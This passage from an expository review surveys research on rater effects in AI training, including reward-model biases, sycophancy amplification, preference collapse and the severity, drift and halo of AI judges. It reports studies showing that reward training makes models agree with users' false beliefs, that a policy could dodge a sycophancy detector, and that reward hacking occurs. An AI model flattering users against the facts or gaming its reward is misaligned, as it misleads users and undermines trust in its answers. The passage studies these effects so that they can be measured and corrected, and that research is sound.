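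- Rewards had weak correlations with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

Fein and colleagues reduced the length, uncertainty and position biases by removing one or more directions from the reward model's internal representation of an answer. Reducing the length bias also raised the average accuracy of answers selected by best-of-64 on new mathematics problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method didn't work for agreement with users, because it reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

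Both studies changed the text and measured the reward without varying the annotators, so they can't show whether a preference for jargon came from a few annotators or from all of them.

### How training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues work out when training on a reward makes sycophancy more common. For each prompt, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. If all answers within each group have the same reward, the odds formula applies directly to the two groups. Training changes little when the starting model almost always corrects the user, because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce.

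Real rewards vary within each group, so the direction of the change can depend on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose both kinds of answer are equally common and every correction has a reward of 0.3. One in twenty agreeing answers has a reward of 2 and the rest have 0, so agreeing answers average 0.1. Under light optimisation (τ = 1), corrections become slightly more common. Under heavy optimisation (τ = 0.1), the model almost always gives one of the few high-scoring agreeing answers. Average rewards predict the direction when optimisation is light, but the highest rewards matter more as it gets heavier.

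Shapira and colleagues trace the average rewards back to annotators' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. Suppose annotators choose agreement 55% of the time in nine-tenths of these pairs, but only 10% of the time in the rest. Agreement gets 50.5% of all votes, but its average log-odds are −0.04, so correction gets the higher average reward.

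The researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then applied best-of-n to a standard starting model's answers. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the rewards favoured agreement and fell on the others. The average gaps came from a different model's answers, so this tested whether the gaps predict the change in sycophancy. A version of the policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic than the starting model, but this is weaker evidence for the mechanism because it involves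 one finished model and no variation in the reward.

The experiment varied prompts and answers but not annotators. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts may reward agreement with their own mistakes, which independent annotators are less likely to share. PRISM's design would carry this risk because people scored answers to prompts they had written. To test the conjecture, researchers could have prompt writers and independent annotators judge the same answers, then train a reward model on each group's judgements.

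The researchers also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the simple case where each group of answers has a single reward, the penalty equals the amount by which the agreeing group's reward exceeds the other group's. They didn't train a policy with this correction. A developer who used it would need to detect agreement reliably, or the policy could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

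### When a small majority takes over

The same formula can underrepresent minority preferences even when no annotator is biased. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer answer A, 49% prefer B, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The reward gap is only 0.04. After training, the policy gives A 60% of the time if the penalty weight τ is 0.1, 69% if τ is 0.05 and 98% if τ is 0.01. With no penalty, it always gives A, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

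Setting τ to 1 would reproduce the 51% share here, but only because the starting model was neutral. If 60% of people prefer A and the starting model gives A 80% of the time, the odds of A become 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the policy gives A 86% of the time. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that this happens even with a perfect reward model, because the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model's bias.

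One method replaces the KL penalty with the entropy of the policy's answers, which rewards variety. The best policy then gives each answer with probability proportional to e^reward, which matches the preference shares implied by the Bradley-Terry model. In practice, the method had to be restricted to text that resembles natural language. On Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, it brought the policy 29% and 41% closer to the shares implied by the reward model than standard training did. This measure doesn't show that the policy got closer to people's actual preferences, since the reward model may represent them badly.

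Matching the labels isn't always desirable. If 60% of annotators pick the correct drug dosage and 40% pick a wrong one, a policy that matched their votes would give the wrong dosage 40% of the time. A policy trained from a neutral starting model with τ at 0.1 would give the correct one 98% of the time. Sharpening helps when the minority votes are random errors, but it does harm when they are real preferences.

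In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did vary the annotators, although GPT-4 simulated them. They created pairs of groups with different preferences and changed how many members of each group contributed labels. They trained a reward model on each mixture of labels, then used PPO to train a policy based on Tulu2-7B. Using each group's preferences as the standard, GPT-4 judged how often the policy's answers beat the original model's. The reward accuracy in this table is for the first pair of groups.

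| Majority to minority | Reward accuracy, minority | Minority win rate, first pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 70.4% | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| 2:1 | 48.8% | 44.0% | 51.7% | 48.9% |
| 6:1 | 45.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| 10:1 | 42.0% | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

A win rate below 50% means training made the model worse for that group. At a ratio of 10 to 1, this happened to the minority in all three pairs, while the majority's win rates stayed between 52% and 58% throughout. The test used only 50 prompts, so any one difference could be due to chance, but the decline in the minority's win rate from equal groups to 10 to 1 was consistent.

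The MaxMin method trains a separate reward model for each group and assigns each annotator to the model that best explains their choices. It then repeatedly updates the policy to help whichever group is currently worst off. In these simulations, the minorities' win rates rose to between 55.6% and 60.0%, with little or no loss to the majorities. But the method still faces the problem that Shirali and colleagues pointed out, that comparisons alone can't show which group is worst off.

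The groups had different preferences but were equally severe. The results show that the composition of the annotator pool can change a policy, but they don't measure the effect of harsh scoring.

### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

Most research on rater effects measures only the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. It is uncertain how well this accuracy predicts the behaviour of the trained policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced different policies.

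Accuracy counts a reward model's mistakes without regard to their direction. Suppose two reward models are each wrong on 25% of pairs, but one's mistakes are scattered while the other's all favour agreement with the user. A policy can exploit the second model by agreeing more, although both have the same accuracy. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are used to measure it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that reward models that were accurate on an existing dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

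Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, examined reward models that adapt to individual users with reward-guided decoding, which adds the reward to the language model's own score for each possible next word or word fragment. They measured how often this combined score ranked the user's preferred answer first, and compared that with the reward model's own accuracy. Kendall's rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.08 to 0.31 on summaries of online posts, depending on the size of the language model, and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM.

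The method LoRE had a reward accuracy of 82.6% and a combined score of about 81%. MPU had a reward accuracy of 76.8%, but its combined score was only between 50% and 55%, which was worse than using the language model without any reward. The researchers had both figures for only eight methods on the summaries, too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

To test the generation of new answers as well as the ranking of existing ones, Rezk and colleagues asked models to write titles for researchers' papers and compared them with the researchers' own titles. Methods whose reward accuracy differed by 20 points produced titles of almost the same quality. Showing a 7-billion-parameter language model examples of the user's earlier preferences worked better than using any of the reward models, by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words.

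Reward-guided decoding is a demanding test for reward models trained to score complete answers, because they must score unfinished ones. The researchers didn't fine-tune a policy on the rewards, so the low correlations they found may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

Other results give more support to accuracy as a predictor of downstream performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict reward models' best-of-n performance. This is plausible because best-of-n, like accuracy, uses only the order of complete answers. For reinforcement learning, the paper found that results also depended on whether the policy and reward model came from the same model family. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its accuracy scores predict best-of-n and PPO results for personalised models better than other benchmarks do.

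A policy trained with DPO also implies a reward for each answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found little or no correlation between the accuracy of these implied rewards and the quality of the policy. Correcting for annotator bias may therefore raise accuracy by a point or two without visibly affecting the policy. A correction that barely changes accuracy may still matter if it removes a bias the policy could exploit.

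### The format of training and evaluation

How people evaluate the final answers can also change which training data look better. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues traced ratings and comparisons from the labels through to a policy. Most of the conflicts between the two formats involved a tie, but the formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of the human comparisons, or about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

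GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels conflicted about as often as people's, in 58% of 42,000 comparisons, but it called more ties and named opposite winners in only 8.9%. Some of the conflict in people's labels was probably ordinary disagreement between annotators. Agreement between one annotator's choices and the majority choice of three others was just 62.7%, even with half credit when only one side called a tie. The annotators' explanations suggest that the format also mattered. In one example, annotators comparing two answers preferred the denser one, while those rating it marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

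Bansal and colleagues trained their reward models on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human labels. They trained one model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People then evaluated the chosen answers to 553 new instructions against those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons.

| How people evaluated the answers | Gain in win rate, trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, trained on comparisons |
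|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are relative to a randomly chosen Alpaca-7B answer, which won 33.9% of human comparisons. Training on comparisons had a clear advantage when people compared answers. When people rated answers instead, that large advantage disappeared. Training on ratings came out 0.7 points ahead, which is too little to establish a winner with 553 instructions. The advantage may have disappeared because ratings produce more ties, which would hide small improvements.

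The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator, and it persisted when the researchers used a different reward model or fine-tuned the policy on the selected answers. It also persisted when they converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the loss function alone can't explain it, and the judgements must differ between the formats.

Later matched tests by Wang and colleagues and by Ahrabian and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model on benchmarks, but they don't settle whether the preferred policy changes with the evaluation format. The question matters for rater effects because an evaluation can share the training data's bias. If the same annotators mark down refusals during both training and evaluation, a policy that refuses too little will appear to have improved.

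### The missing experiment on severity

These studies changed different parts of the process, and only one changed the mix of annotators.

| Study | What the researchers varied | How they tested the effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Features of the text, and training pairs with those features | They didn't |
| Fein and colleagues | Features of the text | Best-of-64, for the length correction |
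| Shapira and colleagues | Users' stated beliefs and types of answer | Best-of-n, and one existing PPO policy |
| Xiao and colleagues | The penalty in policy training | PPO |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | The mix of simulated annotators' preferences | PPO |
| Rezk and colleagues | Methods of learning personal rewards | Reward-guided decoding |
| Bansal and colleagues | Ratings or comparisons | Best-of-64 and fine-tuning |

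None of these studies varied severity alone and then trained a policy. Gooding and Mansoor trained policies on data with different levels of agreement, which is a different variable from severity. Raj's small policy experiment corrected each person's slope as well as their offset.

A direct experiment could use answers of known quality and simulated annotators whose ratings differ only by a constant offset. In one version, the same annotator would rate every answer to a prompt. In another, harsher annotators would rate all the answers that contain lists. Both versions would use the same reward models and τ. If the theory is right, severity should leave the policy almost unchanged in the first version and make it use fewer lists in the second. Repeating the second version with several values of τ would show how closely real training follows the odds formula.

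## Do AI judges remove rater effects?

Developers now use AI judges for many of the ratings and comparisons they once collected from people. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two. Low cost is a large part of the appeal. For the essay-scoring audit in *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli made 110,571 calls to language models for about $460.

A developer who uses one AI judge for every rating prevents an answer from scoring lower than its rival just because a harsher annotator rated it. But all the labels then share that judge's other biases, with no second annotator to dilute them. Differences in severity also return when the developer mixes judges or replaces one.

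### How severe are AI judges?

In Sunkavalli's audit, twelve judges from four providers each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times, on five criteria worth 1,000 points in total. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already scored. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, although no independent source has confirmed the date. Within each set, the judges all scored the same essays, so simple averages are enough to compare their severity.

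On the Brazilian essays, eleven of the twelve AI judges were harsher than the human raters. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them.

On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient of the eleven AI judges were 15% to 33% of the score range apart, depending on the set of essays. The two trained human raters were within 1% of each other. This comparison is a little unfair, because the extremes of eleven judges will usually be further apart than two people, but the standard deviation of severity was still about 8 to 15 times as large for the AI judges as for the human raters.

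A judge's severity in one setting poorly predicted its severity in another. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge of the Brazilian essays but only the sixth harshest of eleven on the English ones. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge of the Brazilian essays, scored the English essays lower than human raters did, by 19% of the scoring range. Judges can also be too generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges scoring chatbot answers one at a time gave high, tightly clustered scores that often failed to separate better answers from worse ones.

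A developer can correct an AI judge by having people score a sample, calculating how far the judge's scores are above or below theirs on average, and adjusting all its scores to remove that difference. With a sample of 100 Brazilian essays, this reduced the root mean squared error from 191 points to 160. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, an inexpensive Amazon model, wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction and 10% after it, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%.

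### Severity that depends on the text

Subtracting one number fully corrects a judge's severity only if the judge is equally severe about everything. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Much of this difference could come from sorting the essays by the same human scores, since some essays are in the top fifth because a person happened to overrate them, and any second score will tend to be lower. Sunkavalli avoided this problem with the English essays by sorting them by one person's scores and comparing the judges' scores with another person's. The judges still compressed the scale in two of the four sets, but not in the third, and in the fourth the pattern reversed.

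In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) looked for uneven severity in hate-speech ratings. They used a dataset in which people answered ten questions, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide, about each social media comment. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions for 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. The researchers then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from people's answers.

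All nine models flagged comments as hateful more readily than the median person, which Sachdeva and Boudol call low severity because a high score means a more hateful comment. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52.

The models' severity varied by question, though. Given their general severity, they were more likely than expected to apply the overall label "hate speech", but most were less likely than expected to mark a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. After reading the largest disagreements, the researchers suggest that the models interpreted these questions more literally than people did.

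The models' severity also varied with the group a comment targeted. In a larger set of 5,990 comments, a model's severity toward a group differed significantly from its general severity in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human-based scores predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. Because the baseline comes from human ratings, these differences could reflect bias in the models or in the human raters.

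Measuring agreement between judges wouldn't have revealed all of this. When Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the scale from the models' answers, the thresholds for the question about violence were in the wrong order, which can happen when judges seldom use the middle categories. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.758 for that question.

### Wording, order and repetition

Rewording an AI judge's instructions can change its severity even when the meaning stays the same. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the ranking of judges from harshest to most lenient hardly changed in Portuguese (Kendall's correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

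Question order also affects ratings, at least for weaker models. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed their ten questions, so that the one about genocide came first, most models flagged comments less readily. The change was significant only for the four least capable of the nine models. GPT-OSS 120B changed most. Its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%.

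Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried smaller changes: typos, extra line breaks, and synonyms for five words. Seven judges scored the same answers with the original prompt and with each altered one. The researchers then fitted a graded response model, which gives each answer a single quality but lets each version of the prompt have its own slope and thresholds. They took two measures from it:

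- **Variation between prompts.** Among answers that got the same score, how widely does the estimated quality vary? The measure is how much that spread changes from one prompt to another (its standard deviation divided by its mean). Choi and colleagues accept values up to 0.10.
- **Reliability.** This is the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error. They accept values of at least 0.70.

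The table shows the results for helpfulness on HelpSteer2.

| Judge | Variation between prompts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Only the first two judges met both standards here, and no judge met them on every criterion tested. All seven fell short on reliability for HelpSteer2's coherence scores. In a separate test on dialogues, more detailed instructions usually made judges more consistent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well often helped further, but made GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five criteria.

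The first measure can miss a change in severity. If a typo lowered every score by one point, the same answers would still be grouped together, and the spread within each group would barely change. Four prompts also give only a rough estimate of variation.

A judge may give different scores to the same prompt. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* collected ten scores for each answer, with some randomness switched on, and at least one in five differed from the judge's most common score. Averaging repeated scores deals with this variation. But most of Sunkavalli's judges were already consistent with a single score, and repeated scoring did not bring the result closer to the human one.

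### When a provider updates the judge

A company can replace the model behind a judge in the middle of a project. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
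| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions even within one model family. If a developer scored last year's answers with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, the new answers would appear 133 points worse even if they were equally good. A reward model trained on both batches could learn this false difference.

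The developer can catch most such shifts by having both versions score the same small set of answers. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point change needed about 100 essays. The comparison requires access to the old version, which the provider can withdraw, as happened to Sunkavalli with Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

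### Do AI judges show more halo than people?

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation remaining between a rater's scores on different criteria after the Rasch model accounts for the essay's overall quality and the rater's severity. In the planned analysis, this correlation averaged 0.26 for the AI judges and 0.15 for trained human raters. But the AI judges scored Brazilian essays, while the human raters scored English essays on different criteria.

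When Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same criteria the human raters used, the result reversed, and the median judge showed less halo than either human rater. Its halo was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because this second check came after the first result was known. Asking for each criterion's score in a separate call reduced halo for most judges, and the median across six inexpensive judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

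### What judges do with contested pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an AI judge declares more ties when human annotators disagree. They used a standard judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and counted how often the judge picked a winner.

| Human judgements of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
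| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about pairs that annotators disagreed on as about pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive about pairs with disagreement overall, but not about those where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

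An AI judge can reasonably name a winner even when annotators disagree. If three annotators prefer answer A and one strongly prefers B, a judge that has to report the majority view can fairly choose A. A tie would also misrepresent the annotators' preferences, since none of the four was indifferent.

More importantly, the judge tended to take the same side. In contested MultiPref pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both answers refused, those that plainly stated an inability to help lost 71% of the time, while those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77%. WildBench's judge also preferred compliance on all 21 comply-or-refuse prompts that the researchers had found among the benchmark's most divisive. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to refuse less, although the human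 annotators disagreed about whether it should.

The experiment dates from 2025 and newer judges may behave differently. None of the 2026 studies described here repeats it.

### Training a judge to predict the vote

Instead of naming a winner, a judge could predict what share of people would prefer each answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to do this. Their most successful method was reinforcement learning with one vote per pair. If the model predicts a probability p that people prefer B, and y is 1 when the recorded vote went to B and 0 otherwise, then

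reward = 1 − (p − y)²

A model gets the highest average reward by predicting the true share of voters who prefer a response. If 60% of voters prefer B, predicting 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.76, while predicting 1 gives 0.60. The model doesn't need several votes on the same pair, because it can learn from many similar pairs.

On held-out pairs, the trained Gemma model's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.107 when the untrained model reasoned step by step and then stated a probability. The trained model's verdict also stayed the same in 89% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, up from 81%. But rescaling the untrained model's internal probabilities reduced the error to 0.084, so most of the reduction in error was possible without training. Training made more difference for Qwen, whose error was 0.089 after training and 0.117 after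 rescaling.

Li and colleagues also found that 50,000 pairs with one vote each worked better than 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. This result isn't enough to guide annotation purchases, because they used reinforcement learning for the first set and supervised training for the second. Either the data or the training method could explain the difference.

The votes came from another AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied about 110,000 of them, each time playing a randomly chosen persona. The judges therefore learned from one model's simulation of how people would differ. The only test against people used 1,000 comparisons with three human votes each, reduced to a majority. The trained Gemma model matched 73.2% of these majorities, and GPT-4 matched 66.5%. This shows that the Gemma model can often predict which option most people choose, but not that it can predict how their votes divide.

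### Are the same cases hard for people and for judges?

AI judges' scores differ from people's in more than severity. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, examined the differences that remained after adjusting for severity. Eight people and 17 open-weight models had rated 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the AI judges' ratings. For each summary and criterion, they then calculated the average gap between the actual ratings and the ratings the model predicted, and treated a large gap as a sign of a hard case.

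The AI judges' and people's estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but the cases they found hard barely overlapped, with a correlation of 0.09. Consistency with the article was harder for the AI judges, with 75% of cases above their median difficulty, compared with 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people, at 57% compared with 35% for the AI judges.

Random error in the eight people's ratings would weaken the correlation between which cases were hard for people and which were hard for AI judges, even if the same cases were hard for both. The Rasch model also gives each summary a single quality estimate for all four criteria. A fluent summary full of false claims will therefore look hard to judge on consistency, even if every judge correctly gives it a 1. The AI judges had at most 14 billion parameters, and different cases might be hard for larger ones.

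### What should a judge agree with?

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring its agreement with human scores, but those scores also contain rater effects. Suppose half the answers in a dataset are in Spanish, and strict annotators score them a point too low. Answers in the two languages are equally good on average, and quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. Ignoring random error, a judge that scored quality perfectly would have a correlation of 0.89 with the human scores, while a judge that copied the bias against Spanish would have a correlation of 1 and appear more accurate.

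Correcting a judge's severity against a sample scored by people also carries over those people's severity. If they are 50 points too harsh, the corrected judge will be 50 points too harsh. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, each essay has one set of scores from a practice website, with no record of who gave them. So the data can show how far apart the judges are, but not whether Sonnet 4.6 is too harsh or the website too lenient.

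The rating format can also hide what raters think. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes forced choice, where a person must pick one rating, from response sets, where the person selects every rating that seems reasonable. For example, raters might have to label two answers as either harmful or harmless. For the first answer, everyone finds both labels reasonable, and 60% pick "harmful". For the second, 60% accept only "harmful" and 40% accept only "harmless". Forced choice produces the same 60–40 split for both answers. But if an AI judge labels both "harmless", everyone would accept its label for the first answer and only 40% would accept it for the second. Response sets would show this difference.

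Adjusted scores are a better target than raw ones when severity is the problem and the annotators overlap enough to estimate it, but adjustment doesn't determine which people the judge should match. Cong and colleagues compared their seven largest judges with all eight human raters and found a correlation of 0.41 for quality. When they excluded the five crowdworkers and kept only the three experts, the correlation for the same judges rose to 0.69. The Rasch model had already removed each person's constant severity, so the crowdworkers must have differed from the experts in some other way, either by making more random errors or by valuing different things in a summary.
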